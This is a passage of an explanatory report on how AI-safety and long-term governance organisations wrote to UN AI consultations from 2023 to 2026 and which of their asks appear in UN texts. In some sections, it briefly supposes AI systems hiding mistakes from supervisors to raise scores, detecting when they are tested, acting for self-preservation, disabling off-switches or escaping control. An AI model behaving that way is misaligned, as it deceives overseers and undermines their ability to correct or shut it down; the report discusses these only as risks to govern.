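# What AI safety and long-term governance organisations asked of UN AI consultations, and what the UN texts say

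## The UN consultations and the organisations that wrote to them

Since 2023 the United Nations has repeatedly invited written views on how the world should govern artificial intelligence. Companies, universities, charities and private individuals have replied, as have a small number of organisations mainly concerned that AI could cause harm on a very large scale or escape human control. Their contributions relate to four linked processes, none of which makes binding law: the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among states on digital cooperation; the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts; the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body of 40 members; and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting.

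### The four processes and their authors

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021 as a set of shared principles for the digital world, covering AI along with subjects such as internet access, data protection and human rights online. The office of his technology envoy took contributions from the public until 30 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running chronology of the talks. Two ambassadors led the process as "co-facilitators", first those of Rwanda and Sweden, then those of Sweden and Zambia from October 2023. They took more written input until 8 March 2024 and published the zero draft, the first full text for states to negotiate, on 1 April. The UN's 193 member states adopted the final version on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, according to the Stimson Center's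 *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*.

The Advisory Body worked alongside these negotiations. It began in October 2023, published an interim report, took comments on it, and issued its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report opens with a note that the members took part in their personal capacity and that the text represents a majority consensus. No member had to endorse every point. Its recommendations included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and states committed to both in the Compact.

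States settled the details almost a year later, in General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Stakeholders commented on the design early that year. *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (Cavello, 2025) reproduces remarks from an informal stakeholder session on 18 February. Several digital-rights groups also answered a UN survey on the terms of reference, as IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum’s Submission to the UN Survey* describes.

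The Panel's 40 seats drew more than 2,600 applications. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members then elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings need no UN review or approval.

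The Panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that delegations from 163 countries attended and that the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The co-chairs write up the meeting. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea.

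How much a think tank can hope to influence a UN text depends heavily on who writes it. Diplomats negotiated the Compact on behalf of governments, so an outside request needed the support of at least one delegation and could fail if others objected. Such negotiations tend to produce general wording. The Advisory Body was probably easier to persuade, since its members spoke only for themselves and needed only broad agreement, but states were free to ignore its advice.

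The Panel's mandate rules out prescribing policy, so its scientists can describe the evidence that people might lose control of an AI system but cannot recommend a ban. Anyone who wanted the Panel to have a particular scope or particular powers had to argue for them while states were still negotiating the resolution. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything, so a contribution could at most affect the agenda, the discussion or the co-chairs' account of it.

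### What a submission is

A submission is a written contribution to a UN body during an open consultation. Anyone could send one for the Global Digital Compact. The UN's *Global Digital Compact how to engage guide* named governments, the private sector, civil society and individuals, including young people, among the participants. The UN's *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* lists submissions from the LEGO Group, the Club de Madrid (an association of former heads of state and government), Research ICT Africa and at least one person writing under their own name.

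The UN collected contributions to the Compact for consideration and published them online, but submissions are not binding and the UN does not have to respond to them. Even the Secretary-General's May 2023 policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact*, was one "input" to the process.

The arrangement for the Dialogue was similar. Its co-chairs wrote to stakeholders on 18 March 2026 asking for proposals on the meeting's themes, structure and preparation, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The deadline was 30 April, about six weeks later, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. The question about what would make the first Dialogue a success allowed only 300 words. For the Panel's reports, the UN's description of the rules mentions only informal consultation with outside experts.

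An "ask" is a single request in a submission that is specific enough to check against a later text. For example, "Create an international scientific panel" is an ask, but "AI should benefit everyone" is too vague to count.

### The organisations

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit founded in 2014. Its *About us* gives its mission as keeping powerful technologies such as AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology away from "extreme, large-scale risks" and turning them to the benefit of life. It appears to have far more money than the other organisations described here. Its *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to charities. Elon Musk provided seed money for its first research grants, and its endowment comes from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute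 refuses donations from AI companies and governments.

The Future of Life Institute works at the UN in New York and Geneva, where it argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for a new international agency to govern AI, according to its *Policy and Research*. It also prepared a fact sheet on recent AI capabilities for delegations to the first Dialogue (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

The institute worked with the UN before any of the consultations, and by 2023 it had helped to plan part of the UN system that it was writing to. After a UN panel on digital cooperation reported in 2019, eight online roundtables discussed how to carry out its recommendations. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* explains that the UN chose "champions" for the roundtables from organisations that volunteered, based on experience, earlier engagement and diversity. The roundtables contributed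 to the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation of 2020, and the institute became civil society co-champion for the roadmap's work on AI, alongside the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO and two UN offices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, this group recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from inside and outside government.

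The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which opened in Geneva in 2021, is much smaller and more closely tied to the UN. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute set out to make the multilateral system better at reducing global catastrophic risks, and narrowed its work to AI in 2023. A year after its launch, it described itself as building an interface for "longtermist engagement with the UN system". Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now.

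Much of the Simon Institute's work is training. It briefs diplomats in Geneva and New York, demonstrates AI systems to them, and has run workshops to support the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The foundation Good Ventures reports that its partner Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, later recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years.

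The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank in Whitehall, London, founded in about 2019 (its undated *About* page gives only "five years ago"). It aims to make the world more resilient to extreme risks, and its main audience is the British government. At the UN, it mostly contributes to consultations. Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million for it over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more from other donors. The Future of Life Institute, which also submitted to the consultations, gave it another $769,000, according to the institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)*.

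When all three organisations ask for the same thing, their requests are not three independent judgements. Two of them have had the same large funder, and one has paid another. They have also written together. The Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gathered 41 people from 25 organisations, including the Simon Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

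The organisations are not a single movement, however. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, among its influences. The Future of Life Institute denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

Four other organisations come up less often:

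- The Global Priorities Institute is a University of Oxford centre where philosophers and economists have studied how to do the most good with limited resources.
- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the same university, researches the technical and political sides of governing AI.
- The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI policy in the United States and Europe, and it took part in the joint submission of 2023.
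- The Centre for Future Generations is a Brussels think tank, and CFG describes its advanced AI programme as helping policymakers judge how much autonomy AI systems should have.

### Terms and models

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of vital systems. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome. Submissions do not always distinguish the two. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for instance, uses "extreme risks" for threats ranging from engineered pandemics to a major AI accident in critical infrastructure, most of which would be catastrophic but not existential.

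Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This could lead to a catastrophe, but one could also happen with people fully in charge, for example if someone used AI to design a pathogen. A UN text that warns of misuse therefore does not necessarily address loss of control. A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that states would agree to prohibit. Many of the organisations' requests concern "advanced AI", the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which some sources call frontier AI or foundation models.

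Submissions repeatedly cite two existing bodies as models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change for governments, which approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An "IPCC for AI" would supply knowledge, while an "IAEA for AI" would need access to laboratories or data centres, which states are likely to find much harder to grant.

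### Comparing asks with texts

A request counts as adopted if the later UN text contains it in substance. It counts as partly adopted if the text includes the idea but drops or weakens a detail the submitter specified, such as how often a body meets or what it may do. Otherwise it counts as absent. By this rule, the Advisory Body's own recommendation of a dialogue twice a year would be partly adopted, because states created one that meets once a year. Deciding which requests were partly adopted takes some judgement, and readers may reasonably classify a few cases differently.

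Even a close match between a request and a UN text does not prove influence. Hundreds of others may have made the same request, particularly a popular one like a scientific panel, or the UN may already have had the plan. The 2020 roadmap announced that the Secretary-General intended to set up an AI advisory board, as CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* noted at the time, and the Advisory Body followed three years later. An organisation that first asked for such a body in the spring of 2023 would have seen it created within months without having influenced the decision. The Future of Life Institute has a better claim to influence because it was in the group that recommended the idea for the roadmap, but it shares that claim with two governments and several parts of the UN.

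Stronger evidence of influence would be an unusual phrase that appears first in a submission and then in the text, a change between two drafts that follows a specific comment, or a drafter's own account of where an idea came from. Organisations can also influence a text without leaving a public record. The Simon Institute runs workshops and also gives private support to people working on these negotiations. If a delegate picked up a proposal through this support and argued for it in the negotiations, the final text would match the institute's submission even though the submission had not influenced it.

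## First submissions to the Global Digital Compact, 2023

The public consultation on the Global Digital Compact ran from June 2022 to the end of April 2023. In *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), the internet governance specialist Konstantinos Komaitis counted 178 submissions, including one duplicate. Only 25 dealt with every theme on the UN's agenda, which ranged from internet access to AI. Few submissions came from the global South, and no African government sent one of its own.

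Organisations mainly concerned with severe risks from AI sent only a few submissions. The United Nations lists one from the Simon Institute, one from the Future of Life Institute, and one from "25 stakeholders in the field of AI", a group that the Future of Life Institute brought together. The list also includes the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the long-term future, and Concordia Consulting, apparently the Concordia that took part in the group of 25.

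### The Simon Institute's submission

*The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, a short paper by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, covers only foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute first held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, diplomats, companies, international civil servants and civil society. It then read the other submissions and chose a subject that would complement them. This comparison was limited because it included only submissions made by 31 January 2023, when the UN had received about a dozen of the papers now on its list. Those from Google, Microsoft, China and the United States arrived later.

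According to the institute, developers "grow" foundation models through human feedback more than they design them. The models gain new capabilities as developers use more computing power, but nobody can predict which ones. Even their engineers do not know how these "black boxes" reach their conclusions. The institute concluded that nobody could yet reliably align such systems with human values. It hoped that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, would change this.

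This account is roughly right but very compressed. Human feedback comes late in training, and most of a language model's abilities come from an earlier stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The institute also treated understanding a model and shaping its behaviour almost as one problem. Engineers might understand how a model reaches a decision and still not know how to change it, or they might train a model to behave well without understanding why it does.

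The institute warned about loss of control in only one sentence. It wrote that experts fear AI could weaken people's control of critical infrastructure and manipulate them psychologically if developers keep scaling up these models. It named no experts and did not explain how this might happen. Although the institute was founded to reduce global catastrophic risks, it did not use the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction" in the submission, probably because it was writing for diplomats.

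The institute proposed four principles for the Compact:

- AI's problems and their solutions converge, so the Compact should promote reliable interpretability tools.
- The Compact should balance expertise with democratic input. The UN lacks technical knowledge, most of which is in companies and universities, but AI will affect everyone and everyone should have a say.
- Someone should be accountable for foundation models. A handful of large corporations lead their development, single countries struggle to regulate those corporations, and the black-box problem makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm.
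- Governments at every level should take risks into account as they develop advanced AI. The institute recommended a UN Development Programme framework and work at Oxford on "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

It also proposed four actions, which are more concrete. One was to build expertise within the UN through scholarships that would take specialists from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. Another was for the UN Futures Lab, then still a proposal, to hire people to forecast AI's opportunities and harms, much as the research group Epoch does. A third was for citizens' assemblies to supplement a UN board of AI experts. The institute did not ask the UN to create this board and seems to have assumed it would exist, since the Secretary-General had announced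 plans for one in 2020.

The institute wanted independent auditors to check advanced systems, and wanted countries to coordinate this work through a forum similar to the IAEA's Regulatory Cooperation Forum, where nuclear regulators exchange experience. This is a much milder proposal than an IAEA-style agency with its own inspectors. The institute called audits a "win-win" because, it said, companies are eager to prove that they are trustworthy. That seems optimistic, since a company that expects to fail an audit may prefer a lenient auditor or none at all, and the institute did not propose making audits compulsory.

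The third action was for states and companies to share information about AI incidents, using compatible reporting standards. The institute wanted special attention for poorer countries, where incidents are often underreported. It added that human rights bodies could take up whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI. The whistleblowing request is probably the most directly relevant to loss of control, because a company's employees may be the only people to see a dangerous result before the company releases a system.

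Finally, the institute asked for safety standards that work across borders, developed through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Countries could keep different standards that reflected their values, as long as these were compatible enough to prevent a race to the bottom. As an example of what companies could contribute, it cited Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, but wrongly described it as a set of hard-coded rules. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, and the trained model is still a black box.

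Several of these requests, particularly the auditing forum, the reporting standards and the whistleblowing rights, are specific enough to check against a later text. But the actions do not fully match the institute's diagnosis. None would fund interpretability research, which the institute presented as the way to make these systems safe, or slow the growth of the models, although the warning about infrastructure depends on developers continuing to scale them up.

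### Do bias and loss of control have the same causes?

The Simon Institute listed bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality as risks of existing models, and added the possible loss of human control. It attributed all of these to a lack of accountability in how companies develop foundation models and a lack of interpretability tools. In a table at the end, it paired bias with "self-preservation" (usually meaning that an AI system acts to avoid being shut down or changed) as risks with similar origins and solutions. If the institute was right, people who worry about discrimination today and people who worry about uncontrollable AI in the future can support the same measures. That shared interest would have been useful at the UN, where discrimination was much more familiar than uncontrollable AI.

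The argument has some merit. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions and the model learns to mark down women. Suppose another model learns to hide its mistakes from its supervisors because this earns it higher scores. Both behaviours emerged from training without a programmer writing them, and both developers could miss the problem because they cannot see it by inspecting the model's internal workings. An outside auditor or a legally protected employee could help expose either one.

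Even so, not all the listed problems come from these two gaps. A bank could score loan applicants with a simple published formula that everyone understands and still discriminate, if the formula reflects past discrimination. Surveillance fits the argument even less well. If a government uses face recognition to follow its critics, the system is doing what the government wants, and better interpretability tools might only help to improve it. Lack of accountability explains more of the listed problems than lack of interpretability does.

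The remedies differ too. An auditor can often find bias by comparing thousands of a model's decisions, without looking inside the model. Loss of control might happen only once, with a system that had passed every test, perhaps because it could detect when it was being tested. Sharing incident reports would help less if the first serious incident were irreversible, though reports of near misses would still help somewhat. Conversely, limits on training or a reliable way to shut a system down would do almost nothing about bias in a hiring tool.

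The case for common measures is therefore strongest for auditing, whistleblowing and liability. Making that case also carried a risk for the institute's cause, since states could adopt all of these measures for fairness and privacy without mentioning loss of control.

### The Future of Life Institute's consultation

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute sent its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The opening letter presents the institute as the creator of the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the earliest sets of guidelines for AI. That month the institute also consulted 41 people from 25 organisations, and it published the results in April. The results represent the group's views, so they do not reliably show what the institute itself wanted.

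The group included the AI company DeepMind, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Brookings, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of AI. By a rough count, eight of the 25 organisations worked largely on severe risks from AI or on the governance of advanced AI, and they supplied nine of the 41 participants. Chile's national AI centre alone supplied seven.

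The Future of Life Institute ran the consultation in three rounds. From 1 to 10 March, participants answered a survey with six questions, two of them adapted from the UN's own form. They submitted 224 ideas, including 93 principles and 63 commitments or actions. The institute's staff sorted these 156 proposals into groups and put them on an online platform, where participants cast 458 votes for or against them and left 56 comments. The last round was a one-hour call to discuss the results. Participants could give their views anonymously throughout.

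This was a fairly weak test of what the group agreed on, because there were only about three votes per proposal and staff then condensed the favourites into a short summary. The annexes reproduce about 50 of the proposals but give no vote counts.

The summary has five principles:

- Mitigating risks throughout the AI lifecycle: developers should identify and reduce risks to individuals, groups and society during design, development and deployment.
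- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to understand and inspect what AI systems produce, learn about the systems' limits, opt out and challenge errors.
- Accountability of stakeholders: someone should be responsible for the output of every deployed system, and governments should create incentives to close gaps in accountability.
- Fairness: developers should examine how their systems treat different groups, and should protect ideas and perspectives that are not dominant.
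- Shared prosperity: people everywhere should have access to AI that helps to solve their most pressing problems.

Participants thought that the UN should mainly bring countries together, since it is the only forum that includes all of them. They were less keen on the UN writing yet more principles, which companies could use for "ethics-washing", or looking responsible without changing much. They also doubted that states with conflicting interests could agree on regulatory guidance that put democracy and human rights first.

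The summary's main institutional request is for a body like the IPCC to analyse the most important AI challenges and build a consensus on them. One of the proposals in the annexes, for a "High-Level Panel of AI Experts", argues that this is needed because developers share what they have learned about reducing risks only selectively, or keep it secret to protect a competitive advantage, and because no credible body produces assessments that experts agree on. The panel would act as a clearing house for information and make recommendations.

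The IPCC is an odd model for this problem because it relies on published research, and a panel that did the same could not see what companies keep secret. The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, whereas this panel would have made recommendations. The summary leaves out both the complaint about secrecy and the power to recommend, so its request is vaguer but closer to how the IPCC works.

Komaitis concluded that the 2023 submissions as a whole did not support new processes. However, this conclusion rests largely on 26 submissions that mentioned the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting, and the need to avoid duplicating it. AI had no comparable UN forum, and the Compact's zero draft included a scientific panel on AI a year later.

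Participants also wanted the UN to monitor AI more closely. It could add information on technology to its Common Country Assessments, which analyse the development of individual countries, and use them to build a database of AI accidents. The Futures Lab could measure AI's actual and possible effects and publish the data.

On autonomous weapons, the group asked for agreed procedures for matters such as reporting incidents, de-escalation and auditing military AI. It also asked for a ban on non-human control over nuclear launches to be considered, the only red line among its requests to the UN.

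The institute mentioned an IAEA for AI only in a footnote to its request for an IPCC-like body. It noted that others had proposed one and that such an agency could, in theory, have enforcement authority over high-risk systems, but it did not ask for one itself.

### How pooling changed the message

The summary does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control over AI in general. In the same month as the consultation, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the pooled document contains no similar call.

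Comparing the summary with the individual proposals in the annexes shows where the Future of Life Institute softened or dropped a request:

| Subject | Individual proposal | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launches | The Compact could recommend a general ban on non-human control, building on commitments by the UK and the US | "Consideration" of a ban |
| Research and development | All stakeholders should set guardrails, because companies have no publicly known agreement on safety during research and no shared system for reporting incidents | Developers should follow safety research and adopt successful practices as soon as possible |
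| Monitoring | Countries should coordinate to identify risky models, for example by measuring the capabilities of the most advanced systems, mandating disclosure or protecting whistleblowers | The UN should measure AI's effects and build an accident database; no mention of whistleblowers |
| Safety research | All stakeholders should re-evaluate its importance, because society is putting short-term benefits ahead of long-term resilience | Research organisations "can" prioritise funding it |
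| Independent testing | The law should require it, with higher standards where errors could do more harm | Governments could give independent parties a mandate to test systems, based on thresholds of risk |
| UN advisory body on AI | The UN should create one with members from inside and outside government | Absent |

The summary tended to turn demands into suggestions, and it focuses more on AI's effects than on what the most advanced systems can do. The change on research and development matters most for loss of control, because a system could escape its developers' control before release. The summary's first principle covers the development stage, but only in general terms.

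Pooling is only part of the explanation, because the individual proposals are also fairly mild. Their strongest general phrase is "large-scale societal risks", and none mentions extinction or loss of control. Some blunter proposals may have received too few votes to reach the annexes, which contain only about a third of the total. The survey may also have discouraged blunter proposals, since it asked for principles related to the UN's 2030 Agenda for sustainable development and urged participants to consider whether their suggestions were viable.

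The Simon Institute did not have to compromise with 24 other organisations, but its submission was just as restrained. Organisations concerned with severe risks seem to have moderated their language for the UN before anyone asked them to.

The summary did not always weaken what participants had proposed, either. The footnote raises the idea of an IAEA for AI, which none of the proposals in the annexes suggests. The annexes mention the agency only in connection with disarmament, so the idea must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a proposal left out of the annexes.

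It is harder to explain why the Future of Life Institute left the advisory body out of the summary. One participant had supported the 2020 roadmap's plan for such a body, which the institute had helped to recommend.

### The organisations that did not write

The Future of Life Institute reported that 52.9% of institutions in the survey had been unaware of the Compact process they were contributing to, and that an equal number of participants did not plan to send a submission of their own. The survey had more responses than organisations, so the figure is better understood as 18 of 34 people. All the respondents had accepted an invitation to discuss AI governance at the UN, so awareness among AI policy organisations in general was probably no higher.

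During the final call, several participants explained why they did not engage. Many organisations had nobody with time to identify and respond to UN processes. They also could not judge whether a submission would be worth the effort, because they did not know how the Compact would affect AI governance, how much difference their views would make, or who was really managing the process. The UN had so many AI initiatives that they were unsure which to choose. The group recommended that the UN appoint organisations as "ambassadors" for particular subjects or regions, to spread information and form coalitions.

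These obstacles may explain why most of the safety organisations in the group of 25 did not make separate submissions. The United Nations lists no submission from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Legal Priorities Project, AI Governance and Safety Canada or The Future Society.

The list has no submission from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience either, but Jess Whittlestone took part in the 2023 consultation on the centre's behalf as a member of the group of 25. Participants could answer anonymously and the annexes give no names, so none of the proposals, including the request for an IPCC-like body, can be attributed to Whittlestone or the centre.

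### A proposal for a treaty

The Millennium Project was much less cautious. It submitted Jerome Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper apparently written with the European Commission in mind, since it suggests what the Commission could do. Glenn defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can solve new problems about as well as a human and can rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. He distinguished it from artificial superintelligence, which would set its own goals without human awareness or understanding.

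Glenn argued mainly that governments could not wait until AGI existed before acting. Some experts thought it could arrive within ten to twenty years, and negotiating and ratifying a treaty, then building a system to enforce it, might take as long or longer. Governments therefore needed to agree early on AGI's "initial conditions", the features that developers build in from the start, because these would determine, or at least influence, whether any later superintelligence was good for humanity.

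Several of his possible conditions deal directly with loss of control. An AGI should undergo continuous auditing, because it could rewrite itself between yearly inspections. It should switch off automatically if it fails an audit and be unable to disable its own off-switch. It should copy itself only under human supervision.

Glenn also described three possible futures. In a hopeful one, states give a treaty enforcement powers, Interpol can immediately freeze an unlicensed AGI, and a UN agency uses an AGI to help govern the others. In a much worse one, countries, companies and criminal groups race to build competing systems, states hastily adopt a treaty that nobody can enforce, and a superintelligence outside human control emerges from the interaction of these systems.

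Glenn was far more explicit about loss of control than the Simon Institute or the group of 25, and he proposed measures specifically for it. But much of the detail is in a scenario rather than in a request to the UN, and he did not explain how to build an off-switch that a system able to rewrite its own code could not remove. He listed a related question as still unanswered: how an AGI could be more intelligent than humans without having more power than them.

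### The UN's response in 2023

The Secretary-General's policy brief on the Compact came out in May 2023, but the United Nations document is dated 25 April, five days before the consultation closed. The group of 25's paper cites a web page that the institute last checked on 10 April, so the group cannot have finished it before then. The paper had little time to influence the brief, and the brief's proposal for an advisory body on AI was already an old plan.

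The brief shares some ideas with the submissions. António Guterres proposed that states and industry launch a joint research effort to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values, which is more concrete than anything the Simon Institute had suggested on interpretability. He also wanted states and developers to document and report cases of harm. His AI proposals do not include an IPCC-like body, an international auditing forum or whistleblowing rights.

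Guterres was also more direct about severe risks than either the Simon Institute or the group of 25. He asked states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution", an idea he took from another UN advisory board, on multilateralism. The brief's objectives include keeping AI under "accountable human control". At a press conference in June, he said that scientists and developers had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously", according to the EA Forum's *UN Secretary-General recognises existential threat from AI*.

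The Compact's co-facilitators did not use this language when they summarised their consultations with states in a letter of 1 September 2023, published by Digital Watch. Their paragraph on AI covers its economic benefits, the need for a better common understanding of its risks, possible regulation and standards, and a "human centric approach". The letter does not mention existential risk, loss of control or a scientific panel.

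## Comments on the Advisory Body's interim report, early 2024

In 2023, before the Advisory Body had members, the UN asked for short papers on global AI governance as background for the new body, and closed the call on 30 September, according to the UN's *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Replies included *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton convenes, and *On Global AI Governance* (2023), an open letter from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.

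A second round of comments followed the interim report, which the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) launched on 21 December. Organisations that had written to the Compact process in early 2023 without a draft to respond to now had numbered paragraphs and could ask for changes to particular sentences.

### Severe risk in the interim report

Only two sentences in the 83 numbered paragraphs of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) deal directly with AI escaping human control. One is in paragraph 29, which covers "larger safety issues". The Advisory Body noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" and the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence, but added in brackets, "even if there are debates over whether and how to assess such threats". In the same paragraph, it was much firmer about autonomous weapons, calling machines that target and harm people by themselves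 a red line that nobody should cross.

In paragraph 30 of its interim report, the Advisory Body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and proposed instead to look at who or what could be hurt. A box groups the risks under individuals, groups, society, the economy, (eco)systems, and values and norms. It includes autonomous weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and "fake friends", but not extinction or loss of control.

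In paragraph 31, the Advisory Body concedes that there is no consensus on how to assess or address the risks. However, it borrows the precautionary principle from environmental policy and concludes that scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis". In paragraph 32, it adds that governments need to be proactive, citing the experience of social media.

The other sentence on control is in paragraph 70, under "institutional function 6", one of seven functions that the Advisory Body said global governance of AI should perform. This function was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The Advisory Body warned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers damage critical infrastructure, and flood markets and public institutions with harmful information. It also could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control" and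 posing still larger risks. It suggested modelling the response on the IAEA's reporting on nuclear safety, the World Health Organization's disease surveillance, and the rules that central banks use to protect the financial system as a whole.

Function 7 was compliance and accountability. The Advisory Body thought the world might eventually need legally binding norms and enforcement, and that the UN had unique legitimacy to develop norms on international security. It did not want the UN to be the sole arbiter of AI governance.

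A table in the interim report estimates how long each task would take to set up. Scientific assessments, horizon scanning and a scale for classifying the risks of AI models could begin within 6 to 12 months. Negotiating norms or treaties would take 24 to 36 months. Enforcement, verification and an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would take more than 36 months, so the measures most relevant to loss of control would come last. The Advisory Body did not explain what an internationally maintained off-switch would be or who would operate it.

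The report ends with questions for the public, including one about what threshold or trigger should identify a red line, perhaps by analogy with the ban on human cloning, and how to police it.

### The consultation's rules

Individuals and organisations could comment through an online form. According to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, the form was available only in English because the UN lacked time and resources, and the deadline was 31 March 2024. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* mentions a later extension. The UN treated all submissions as public and said only that it "may" consider them.

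The form had six boxes, each with a limit of 3,000 characters, so a complete response could run to roughly 3,000 words. This favoured short, specific corrections over long arguments. By her own count, five of Bryson's six answers came within 50 characters of the limit. She repeated her main points because she expected the UN to divide the answers among subcommittees.

*Help the UN design global governance structures for AI* (Wiaterek, January 2024) urged effective altruists to take part and called the consultation a unique opportunity to shape the UN's vision. The UN AI Advisory Body eventually counted more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It also held 18 expert discussions and more than 50 consultation sessions.

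### Seventeen researchers on existential risk

*Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, is probably the most detailed submission on existential risk. Its 17 signatories were 12 researchers at the institute, four people at New York University, and the philosopher Toby Ord, also at Oxford. Bradford Saad was the main author, with help from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo. The signatories wrote in a personal capacity and agreed "broadly" with the text. They supplied replacement wording for many of their requests, so those requests are unusually easy to check against a later text.

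The signatories' main complaint was about paragraph 29, which mentions existential risk only as a concern people have and a possibility, and adds a remark about debates. They feared readers would conclude they need not take the threat seriously. They also listed places where they had expected existential risk to be mentioned but it was not, including the box of vulnerabilities and function 6. The criticism of function 6 is a little harsh, since its sentence about rogue AI comes close to mentioning existential risk.

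The signatories asked the Advisory Body to discuss existential risk seriously and at length, and to recommend a precautionary approach to it. In their suggested paragraph, they wrote that many experts believe AI will pose an existential threat in the coming decades, though experts disagree about the probability. They compared the risk with pandemics, climate catastrophes and nuclear war. Governments take those threats seriously without knowing exactly how likely they are, and the signatories thought AI deserved the same treatment. If the Advisory Body would not go that far, they wanted it at least to acknowledge that extremely severe and irreversible outcomes call for more caution than other risks.

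The signatories relied mainly on authority to make their case. They said it was a mainstream view among leading AI companies, international leaders and relevant experts that advanced AI might cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and a report that the US State Department had commissioned. The character limit only partly excuses their failure to explain how AI might cause extinction, which left a sceptical member of the Advisory Body with little to examine.

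The signatories also wanted to add the precautionary principle to the report's five guiding principles. Their wording follows the UN's Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Governments can often wait for evidence that a technology is harmful and then correct the problem, but not if the harm is irreversible. Paragraph 31 mentions the idea only in passing, but as a guiding principle it would have applied to every new institution.

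Even so, the principle would have settled less than the signatories seem to have hoped. Judging whether a preventive measure is cost-effective requires some estimate of how likely the harm is. The Advisory Body also worried about "missed uses", such as failing to use AI in education where children have no good schools, and the principle gives no way to weigh that loss against a small chance of catastrophe.

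### Open models

The signatories thought the interim report was too favourable to openness in AI. They were mainly concerned about developers publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns during training), because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Even if the original model was safe, other people could remove its safeguards, bring out hidden abilities through further training, or add new ones.

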